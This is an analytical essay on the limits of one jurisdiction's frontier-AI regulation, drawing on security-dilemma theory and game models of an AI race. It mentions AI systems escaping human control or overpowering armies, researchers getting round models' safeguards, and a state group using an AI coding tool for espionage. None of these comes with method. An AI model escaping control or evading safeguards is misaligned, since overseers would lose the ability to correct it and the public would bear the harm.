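# Security dilemmas, verification and the limits of one jurisdiction's AI rules

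## What a single jurisdiction can regulate, and the terms of the question

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people use them almost everywhere. Governments regulate them mainly through national law or, in the European Union, through law that binds all the member states. But the dangers that worry governments most, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or an AI system that escapes human control, can begin in one country and cause harm in another. How much one government or bloc can do about these dangers alone remains disputed.

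If one bloc requires every developer to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, or orders a pause in training, what changes in a laboratory on another continent? In 2025, an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. Vance did not know, and explained his doubt by asking, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats his remark as an example of the old diplomatic problem of knowing whether an adversary will keep its word.

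The bloc's influence over a distant laboratory depends largely on what the laboratory needs from it. If the laboratory sells models in the bloc, it has to run the required tests on at least those models. If it buys its chips there, the bloc can refuse to supply them or attach conditions. If it does neither, the law doesn't directly bind it and can affect it only through example, persuasion or what rivals expect of one another. A pause is also harder to extend abroad than a test, because the bloc can keep a foreign model off its own market, but the foreign company can still train the model and use it elsewhere.

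### Three levers

A government's most direct means of regulating AI is its authority over developers on its own territory, where its courts and inspectors can reach their staff, offices and data centres. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes this episode and a much milder executive order from the same month. The order provides for a government review of new frontier models in the 30 days or so before release, but participation is voluntary and the order is expressly not a licensing requirement. A government may therefore have authority over developers and leave it mostly unused.

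Access to a market is the second lever, and it reaches companies that have no presence in the jurisdiction. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* binds any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had powers to enforce the Act for the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), it can request access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, as preparing for these powers.

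The EU AI Act has less power over AI development that is further removed from a sale in Europe. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, as well as AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does apply somewhat before the sale, because a company that intends to sell in Europe must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. But a laboratory abroad has no obligations to the Commission if it trains a model for its own research or its country's army and never offers it in Europe.

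A jurisdiction may also control something that developers elsewhere need, and for frontier AI the obvious candidate is advanced chips. The newest American measure, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect in November. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports. The Bureau's earlier controls applied to the chips themselves, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes the worry that Chinese companies could rent the same chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. The new rule therefore requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre in any country if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

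Chip controls of this kind limit how much a foreign developer can compute, but they do not by themselves make it test anything. They also work only while chips are hard to get elsewhere, and Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that China is building up its own chip industry. American policy has loosened as well as tightened. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for some chip exports to China with case-by-case review.

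As of late 2026, the United States has all three levers because it has most of the leading developers, a large market and control over exports of the most sought-after chips. China has a large home market and authority over its own developers, but is still working to replace the foreign chips that American law controls. The EU has mainly the market lever, since companies elsewhere build most of the models its citizens use. However, one member state, the Netherlands, licenses exports of the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips.

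A government may have the power to regulate AI but be unwilling to use it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September 2026, no AI bill from the summer's committee work had reached the floor of the US House of Representatives. Later that month, six American companies signed a set of safety commitments at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets this as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) had already observed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be backing away from more ambitious rules for large-scale AI because neither government wanted to fall behind the other.

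### The technical and legal terms

What counts as frontier AI changes as the field advances. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was a frontier model when it came out in July 2026, but a law that defined the frontier by that model's abilities would soon cover ordinary products. Under a recent executive order, official American texts use "Super Intelligence" for the same technology that others call "artificial intelligence".

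Companies make a model by training it, which means adjusting it over weeks or months on very large amounts of data. Running the finished model, for example to produce a chatbot's reply, is called inference. Both take compute, which means the computing work itself or, more loosely, the chips that do it. Compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. A high-end AI chip of 2023 sustains roughly 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so a thousand of them can perform 10^23 operations in about three days.

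That figure has legal meaning. The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Thresholds can differ widely. Baker and colleagues confine their study of international rules to "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Five thousand of the chips in the example above, running for three months, would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, some 150 times the EU's figure.

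A training-compute threshold is convenient because a developer can work out before training starts whether the rule will apply. But compute is only a proxy for what regulators care about. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody fully understands how training compute relates to performance, so a model just under the threshold may be more dangerous than one just over it.

A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so a regulator with power over the developer can have the service switched off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. If the Commission ordered a recall, the developer could take down the download page, but a copy already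 on a disk in São Paulo would still work.

Legislators have treated the two cases differently. The EU's AI Act partially exempts openly licensed models, but the exemption ends once a model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers, according to ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act*. In January 2025 the United States placed export controls on closed weights, as described in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The government never enforced that rule, and the Bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026.

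An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two governments each decide whether to make their developers spend six months on safety tests, and each would rather skip the tests if the other does. Then it is an equilibrium for both to skip them, even if both governments would be happier if both required them. A law in one country settles only that country's choice. The other country will respond in whatever way suits it best, and fear may push it to make the worse choice and skip the tests. International relations scholars call this pattern the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

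Verification is the process by which one party judges whether another is keeping a rule. It relies on monitoring, which is the collection of data. For example, a power meter in a data centre provides monitoring data, and an inspector verifies compliance by checking whether the readings match the training runs that the company declared. Enforcement comes afterwards, for instance as a fine or a stop on chip deliveries. Baker and colleagues base the separation between verification and enforcement on nuclear practice, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, for them to act on. They add that a state's refusal to cooperate with inspectors can itself be grounds for presuming a breach.

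A government can send inspectors and impose fines by itself inside its own borders. To check compliance in another country, it needs either that country's consent or its own intelligence services, which often produce evidence it cannot easily show to anyone else.

### Determining the outcome and influencing it

People often confuse two claims about what one jurisdiction can do. The first is that its rules cannot determine the global outcome, meaning they cannot control what every frontier developer does, including the unwilling ones. The second is that its rules cannot influence the outcome, meaning developers elsewhere would make the same choices without them. People who argue that a rule is pointless because China will not adopt it treat the first claim as proof of the second. Others make the opposite mistake when they take an American company's compliance with an EU rule as proof that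 Brussels sets the terms for the world.

The two claims also need different evidence. One capable developer beyond a jurisdiction's reach is enough to refute the claim that the jurisdiction determines the outcome. Influence is a matter of degree, and measuring it requires estimating what developers would have done without the rule, which is usually the hard part.

Perugini, in *Europe’s regulatory double bind*, doubts that Europe's rules determine outcomes even inside Europe. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 at the earliest. When it fined Google €890 million under a separate law on digital markets in July 2026, President Trump announced a trade investigation the next day. This is decent evidence that using market access as leverage can provoke retaliation, but weaker evidence that the leverage does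 not work. The postponement left the duties on the most advanced models in place, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026.

Whether influence is worth having depends on the danger. If harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of careless developers, a rule that makes half of them careful prevents about half the harm that a global rule would. Baker and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a single insecure system could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction or cause global damage by itself. A state that takes precautions alone may then face much the same danger from other countries' systems, and will have weakened its own industry.

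A jurisdiction that cannot determine the total risk from AI can still reduce or increase it, depending on how developers outside its reach respond to its rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If one jurisdiction's rules lower the risk from three of the developers to 0.2% each and the other two carry on as before, the total falls to about 4.5%. But if the other two rush to take advantage and raise their own risk to 5% each, the total rises to about 10.3%, slightly worse than with no rules at all.

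### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the dispute is therefore about those responses, and no single kind of evidence covers them. The theory of the security dilemma identifies conditions under which one state's restraint reassures another, but whether frontier AI meets those conditions is an empirical question. Game models are more exact. They show which outcomes are equilibria given the players' preferences, but not whether real governments have those preferences. Experiments test whether people play as the models predict, though the participants are rarely heads of government.

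The history of arms control provides evidence from real rivals with real stakes, but the cases are few, and many involve objects that an inspector could count. The comparable work on AI is mostly theoretical. A design study can show that a verification method is conceivable and where it might fail. Baker and colleagues outline six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, and acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies involved. Measurements on actual hardware provide firmer evidence, but only for the workloads and evasion methods that the researchers thought to try.

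The European and American records show what companies did after a rule took effect. They are the best evidence of the rule's influence, if we can separate its effect from what the companies would have done anyway for commercial reasons. Diplomatic texts show what rival governments were willing to sign. That is some evidence of what those governments want, but weaker evidence of what they would do once compliance became burdensome.

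## The theory of the security dilemma, and whether it fits frontier AI

The term "security dilemma" comes from the political scientist John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them can never feel entirely secure, so they keep competing for power. The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article about Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen could overcome their mutual suspicion.

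Given this bleak picture, Robert Jervis (1978) asked in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, "why are we not all dead?" He answered that the dilemma is much stronger in some conditions than in others. For example, a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade, whatever Britain intended.

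Jervis thought that a state's fear of holding back while its rival does not is the main driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive this mistake can wait and see what the rival does. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would stay safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic. JD Vance's doubt about pausing AI while China carries on reflects the same fear of holding back alone.

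### Two variables and four situations

Much of Jervis's theory rests on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. This balance affects arms races because it determines whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on attack. It affects crises because leaders who expect to gain by striking first will not want to wait.

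The other variable is distinguishability, or whether the weapons that protect a state look different from the weapons that let it attack. A fixed fortress cannot be used to invade, but a tank can lead an invasion or stop one. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise one another, get some warning when a neighbour starts buying weapons for attack, and agree to ban those weapons. The signal is never perfect, because an aggressor may also build forts, as Hitler did, and a peaceful state may want offensive weapons to retake lost ground or help an ally.

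The two variables together give four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: Europe before 1914, roughly | A dilemma, but a manageable one: most of history, with forts backed by mobile armies |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible: missile submarines that the other side can hunt down (hypothetical) | Doubly stable: missile submarines that nobody can find |

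Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than which one actually does. Before 1914, European leaders expected the next war to be quick and decisive, as Bismarck's wars had been. They armed fast, and once war seemed likely, each side wanted to move first. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that the same weapons would have made Europe doubly stable if its leaders had understood them.

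In the manageable situation, a build-up adds more to one side's security than it takes from the other's. The other side can make up its loss with a smaller build-up, so the responses shrink. If one side adds 100 tanks and each response is half the size of the one before, the two sides together add about 200. If each response is instead a tenth larger, the total grows without limit.

Submarines illustrate the bottom row because their missiles are good for retaliation but not for destroying other submarines. A state that wanted to disarm its rival would need separate anti-submarine weapons, and a peaceful state could show its intentions by not buying them. An aggressor could still use those weapons if they worked well, but otherwise nobody would gain by attacking.

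### Placing frontier AI in the grid

AI models do not occupy territory, so Jervis's definition of offence has to be adapted. Cyberattack is the most familiar candidate for an equivalent. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point to Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave defenders access first, which Dodge and Hochberg think only delayed the danger. But a defender who finds a flaw can repair it. Whether attackers gain overall depends on how quickly people install the repairs, so the answer is probably different for a large bank and a small hospital. Dodge and Hochberg also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's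 Claude Code for 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. The group broke into about four of roughly 30 targets, which shows that the threat is real but is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do.

The balance between offence and defence looks different if offence means the ability to defeat another great power. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. He argues that even AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect key systems from networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. A country far ahead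 in AI might become much richer and better armed, but it still could not safely invade a nuclear rival. In Jervis's scheme, this counts as an advantage for defence.

Nuclear deterrence also reverses the usual meaning of "defensive". As Jervis explains, a state that can protect its cities from retaliation can threaten others more freely. An AI system that tracked submarines or greatly improved missile defence would therefore count as offensive, even if its builders only wanted to save lives.

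Outsiders mostly cannot tell a civilian training run from a military one. Dodge and Hochberg observe that the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". The political scientist Sarah Kreps adds, in her essay for the RAND volume, that nuclear forces have missiles that can be counted, while progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters. The difference is probably hardest to see during training, because a skill such as finding software flaws is useful to both security engineers and attackers. Civilian and military uses are easier to tell apart later, for example when an army connects the model to its weapons, but foreign inspectors are even less welcome at that stage.

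Jervis argues that even when the type of weapon a state buys reveals nothing about its intentions, the amount it spends on arms is still evidence of them. This evidence is weak for AI, because companies buy enormous numbers of chips for commercial reasons and a large data centre may have no military purpose. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND volume, propose creating a distinction between military and civilian systems through standards that mark the military ones.

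Government rules on AI, like weapons, can be sorted by whether they threaten other countries. A law that makes a country's own developers test their models threatens nobody abroad. With export controls on chips, however, the United States protects itself by making China's supply of computing less certain, which gives China a reason to build up its own chip industry. A government can therefore ease the security dilemma with one AI rule and worsen it with another.

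The longer a lead in AI lasts, the more a state risks by holding back. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in an essay warning against unbridled competition, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. AI research is largely a computer task, so the leader could use its models to speed up its own research and widen the gap. A government that expected this would see even a short pause as a permanent loss.

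There are also good reasons to expect followers to catch up. Brundage himself thinks that other states will not be far behind the United States, because AI companies are not ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their technology. Imitation can also be cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for under $6 million, and Dodge and Hochberg think the company almost certainly used the outputs of Western models, a method called distillation. If following costs far less than leading, a state that falls behind can recover, and getting ahead provides less security than it seems to. Computing power is the most likely exception. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the main chip technologies will last five to ten years.

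Frontier AI could be called doubly dangerous because attack and defence look alike, cyber tools may favour the attacker, and a lead may compound. Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Fearon's argument and the low cost of imitation both suggest the manageable situation instead. The evidence that outsiders cannot easily tell military AI from civilian AI is much better than the evidence about whether attack or defence has the advantage. Defence probably still has the advantage when national survival is at stake. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, and in 1914 leaders believed in an offensive advantage that did not exist.

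If uncertainty is what makes the dilemma dangerous, slow and secretive progress may be worse than fast and visible progress, as Kreps argues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities, and she estimates that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She wants governments to shorten this period and make progress easier to observe, for example through published evaluations or compute tracking. Her argument depends heavily on this openness, and she concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. If Brundage's forecast is nearer the truth, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and more speed would mainly leave less time for safety work.

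### Spirals, deterrence and the problem of motives

The grid describes technology, but a government also has to judge what its rival wants. In the spiral model, both sides seek only security, and each side's precautions make the other more fearful and hostile. In the deterrence model, one side wants an advantage for its own sake and takes the other's restraint as weakness. The models imply opposite policies, and the same behaviour is consistent with both.

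Suppose Washington makes its developers spend six months on safety tests. If Beijing has been racing because it fears American dominance, and it can see that the tests are real, it can safely slow down too. If Beijing wants dominance itself, it will use the six months to catch up or pull ahead. In either case China would have invested heavily in AI before the decision, so that investment wouldn't reveal its motive. Jervis recognized that misjudging a rival's motive can do great harm in either direction. British policy in the 1930s "helped destroy Europe" because the country's leaders were so worried about a needless spiral that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

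In Jervis's account, spirals start because states often cannot read a rival's motives from its weapons and therefore assume the worst. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) calls this inference logically flawed, because a state that has learned nothing new about its rival has no reason to change its opinion. Drawing on formal work by Andrew Kydd, Glaser argues that a build-up does carry information if the rival thinks the builder might already have felt safe. A state that arms despite feeling safe may be "greedy", Glaser's term for a state that wants to expand for reasons other than security.

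In an example with invented numbers, Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington is greedy, and Washington then builds a huge computing cluster for its armed forces. A greedy government would certainly build it, while a security-seeking government would build it only if it felt threatened. If Beijing is sure that Washington feels threatened, either kind of government would have built the cluster, so Beijing's estimate stays at 30%. If Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington feels safe, the estimate rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. If Beijing assumes Washington knows China is peaceful, it can explain the cluster only by greed, and the estimate rises to 100%.

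Governments do reason in this last way. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis quotes this as a failure of empathy, because Acheson was so sure of America's peaceful purpose that he treated other countries' fear as evidence of guilt. In Glaser's terms, a government can slow a spiral by making its own fears known and by accepting that its rival may be afraid too.

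Glaser also points out that greedy states may be insecure as well, so needless provocation can make even a greedy rival more dangerous. Randall Schweller, another political scientist, disagrees, holding that once a greedy state exists there is no security dilemma, only a real conflict of aims. A complication that matters for AI is that a state that seeks only security may start to want an advantage of its own if it believes its rival is greedy, and it will then behave much like the aggressor it fears.

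### The Cold War as a test case

Jervis himself came to doubt that the Cold War, which looks like the obvious case of a security dilemma, was one. If it had been, Jervis (2001) argued in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, the evidence should show that leaders on both sides were preoccupied with defence, regretted the conflict and were open to ways of ending it. He argued that historians had to look for this evidence in the archives, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, and behaviour alone could not settle which it was.

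Jervis concluded from the archival evidence that the root of the conflict was at best a clash of social systems. Soviet leaders had no serious plans to conquer Western Europe, but they expected communism to spread, felt a duty to help it and did not want to freeze the world as it was. American leaders would gladly have frozen it but thought this impossible, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence throughout the world. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls that this conclusion astonished him. He asked Jervis what a security dilemma was if the Cold War wasn't one, and Jervis replied with questions of his own.

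Jervis did think parts of the Cold War fitted the theory. The Soviet Union kept a very large army in Europe, arranged for attack, although its leaders probably never seriously considered an unprovoked invasion after 1950. Western leaders had to assume the worst, and the United States expanded its nuclear options, which threatened the Soviet Union. Jervis thinks a visibly defensive army would have served Moscow better. Reassurance could therefore slow an arms race even if it cannot remove some of the causes of the rivalry.

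He also described a "deep security dilemma," in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but no available arrangement makes both feel safe. This happens, for instance, when each side feels secure only if it has the larger army. The AI rivalry may be of this kind. American policy openly aims at winning, and if Washington feels safe only when it is ahead and Beijing only when it is not behind, even perfect inspection could not make both feel safe. Nobody outside the two governments can read the records that would show whether the rivalry is of this kind.

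The theory's claims about technology also have critics. Glaser cites earlier work in which Fearon found that the frequency of war across broad historical periods contradicts the usual predictions about offence and defence. Jervis's grid is therefore more useful for asking what makes AI rivalry dangerous than for forecasting what the rivals will do.

### Cheating, counting and shared danger

Dodge and Hochberg apply the deterrence model to AI with few reservations. They argue that Beijing supports international rules because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind in advanced models and chips and so gains if everyone else slows down. In their account, Beijing knows that American courts will hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party will make sure that Chinese companies ignore it. As evidence that China would cheat, they cite its record on trade agreements, and German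 and Soviet violations of arms treaties.

The two legal systems do differ, and any treaty would have to deal with that. But China's position behind the United States is poor evidence of its motives, because a greedy state and a frightened one would both want to slow the leader if they were behind. The evidence that Dodge and Hochberg treat as proof of bad intentions therefore fits the spiral model equally well.

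Their other main objection is that it is a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. They describe AI as a general capability and say states compete over its inputs, such as chips, electricity and engineers. They state that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the paper and that they edited it. In the journal version, Dodge and Hochberg extend the doubt to rules on how people use AI models. They note that the American controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 supposedly followed a demonstration that researchers could get round the models' safeguards, and they think no leading model could meet a standard that forbids such workarounds.

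Dodge and Hochberg recommend that the United States act alone to deny its adversaries chips, cloud computing, software and talent, and move as fast as it can. The policy's great attraction is that it doesn't require trusting China. But it does require tracking chips, and they admit that enforcement has gaps. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can learn to track chips well enough to deny them, they will also have part of what they need to verify a limit on them. If China is acting from fear, the policy will also give it more reason to be afraid.

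Most contributors to the RAND volume agree with Dodge and Hochberg that traditional arms control suits AI badly, but they disagree about what the rivals have in common. Fearon sees the main threat in individuals and small groups who use AI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, which endanger Beijing as much as Washington. Brundage fears accidents and misuse as competitors cut corners on safety. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies under which they may relax their safeguards if others do, and that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. The same dynamic therefore already exists among companies within one country, where a government could stop it with rules that bind them all.

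In Jervis's theory, shared danger helps cooperation because it makes an all-out race worse for both sides. It can also mean that a state benefits when its rival is safer. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that the United States would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since a rival that could survive an attack would have less reason to strike first. A government could make the same argument for helping foreign laboratories prevent accidents or keep their models away from terrorists, as long as the help did not also make the models much more capable. But shared danger does not guarantee cooperation, and Jervis warned that when a breakdown would be terrible for both sides, the one that seems readier to risk it can extract concessions from the other.

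Neither side can be sure of the other's motives in advance, so Jervis's most practical advice is to divide one large bargain into many small ones. Each government can then check what the other has done after each step, and neither loses much if the other cheats. The 30-day government review that the United States introduced in 2026 is a step of about this size, whereas a general pause in training would put the whole lead at risk. Even small steps work only if the rival can see them, and each step gives up more the faster a lead in AI compounds.

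## Game models of an AI race, and experiments that test them

A simple game shows when one state's restraint reassures its rival and when it only gives the rival an advantage. States A and B each choose whether to race for the most capable AI or restrain their developers. The payoffs in the table are invented. A higher number means a better result for that state, counting everything it cares about, including economic growth and the risk of an accident.

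| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains while its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| It races while its rival restrains | 5 | 3 |

The games differ only in the last row. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if B restrains and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both restrained.

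In the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, racing alone brings only 3, perhaps because the winner has to live with a dangerous system built in a hurry. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both equilibria, and A's best choice depends on what it expects of B. If q is the chance that B restrains, A's expected payoff is 4q from restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing. Restraint is at least as good when q is 2/3 or more.

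Suppose that A passes a law restraining its developers, and B can see that A enforces it. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 5 from racing and 4 from joining A in restraint, so it races. A ends up with 0, down from the 2 it had when both were racing. In the trust dilemma, B gets 3 from racing and 4 from restraint, so it restrains its developers too, and both states move from 2 to 4 without a treaty. B doesn't have to be certain that A keeps the law, but it must think the chance is at least 2/3. If B suspects a secret programme and puts the chance at one half, it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it will race even if A is keeping the law.

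States can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each state can see what the other did in the last round, and each will race permanently once the other has raced. A state that breaks the truce gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while a state that keeps it gets 4 each time. A state does at least as well by keeping the truce if the chance of a further round is always at least 1/3. If A passes an unconditional law against racing, it removes this threat, because B can then race without provoking A. A law that lapses if the rival doesn't match it would keep the threat. But none of this helps if one round of racing gives a state a lead that its rival can never close.

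### A bloc that is not racing

A third bloc with a large market and no frontier developers of its own can only change what the other two gain. If it made racing worth 1.5 less, for instance by closing its market to companies from any state that races, racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma would bring 3.5 and mutual racing 0.5. The game would become a trust dilemma, in which restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to restrain. With a reduction below 1, racing would still be better whatever the rival did, and with a reduction above 2, restraint would be.

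However, the charge has to apply to racing specifically. If the bloc imposes the same testing costs on every company that sells there, all four payoffs fall by the same amount and neither state has a reason to choose differently. The charge must also be large compared with what a state hopes to gain from a lead. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of military power may care very little about the EU AI Act's fines, even if they matter a great deal to a company.

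The bloc could instead help a state that restrains alone, for example by sharing technology with it. In the trust dilemma, raising that state's payoff from 0 to 1 lowers how confident it must be that the other will restrain, from two-thirds to one half. The same increase doesn't alter a state's best choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The argument over which game it is

People who think a pause is hopeless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until scientists agree that it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered that a unilateral pause would help China, and pointed to a plan announced by Alibaba's chief executive to build superintelligence with investments of over $53 billion. *Are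 we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites this exchange as typical. But Alibaba made its plan while American companies were racing, and in a trust dilemma a Chinese company would have done the same.

Companies face a similar temptation. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of having people check the results. Each company has a private reason to release unchecked systems, because it keeps the profit and spreads the risk over everyone else. Catalini, Hui and Wu want governments to make companies liable for the harm these systems cause, which would lower the payoff from racing. A government can impose liability on every company inside its borders, but nobody has the authority to impose it on two rival states.

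*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the case for racing but argues that they favor restraint. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If so, a state that races invites attack from a nuclear-armed rival whose deterrent is about to fail. It also rushes to build a system that could overpower any army, including its own, if its makers lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in command could use it to overpower the country's democratic institutions. Winning alone is then worth less than mutual restraint, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

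In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. (Their printed table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and restraining alone, but the text makes the intended order clear.) A state with these payoffs should restrain if there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. That conclusion depends heavily on the value given to mutual restraint. If it were 2.5 instead of 10, the necessary chance would rise to two-thirds.

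They also describe a case in which racing is rational. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. A trust dilemma therefore requires more than shared danger. Each state must also believe that if it holds back, its rival is unlikely to build superintelligence.

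### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel and colleagues built a model in which the type of game changes with the cost of a catastrophe. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system and both states suffer. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the cost of the catastrophe, C, relative to that value.

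Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about how to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. The paper's formulas imply that a state gains nothing by breaking the pause once C reaches about 1.6.

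Pausing is much less attractive when the rival races. The pausing state's chance of winning falls to about 18%, while the chance of a catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the reckless state will probably win. Pausing alone therefore makes sense only if C is at least about 8.9. Both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In the wide range between, they face a trust dilemma.

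Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier, because a burst of speed is then less likely to decide the race. Doubling that uncertainty in the model lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize for winning also makes pausing easier. If the loser gets 30% as much as the winner, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

In the model, when one country is well ahead, its law can serve its own interest and still make the other country more eager to race. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both raced or both paused, and C is 2. The leader prefers to pause whatever the follower does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The follower races, because the leader's pause raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%.

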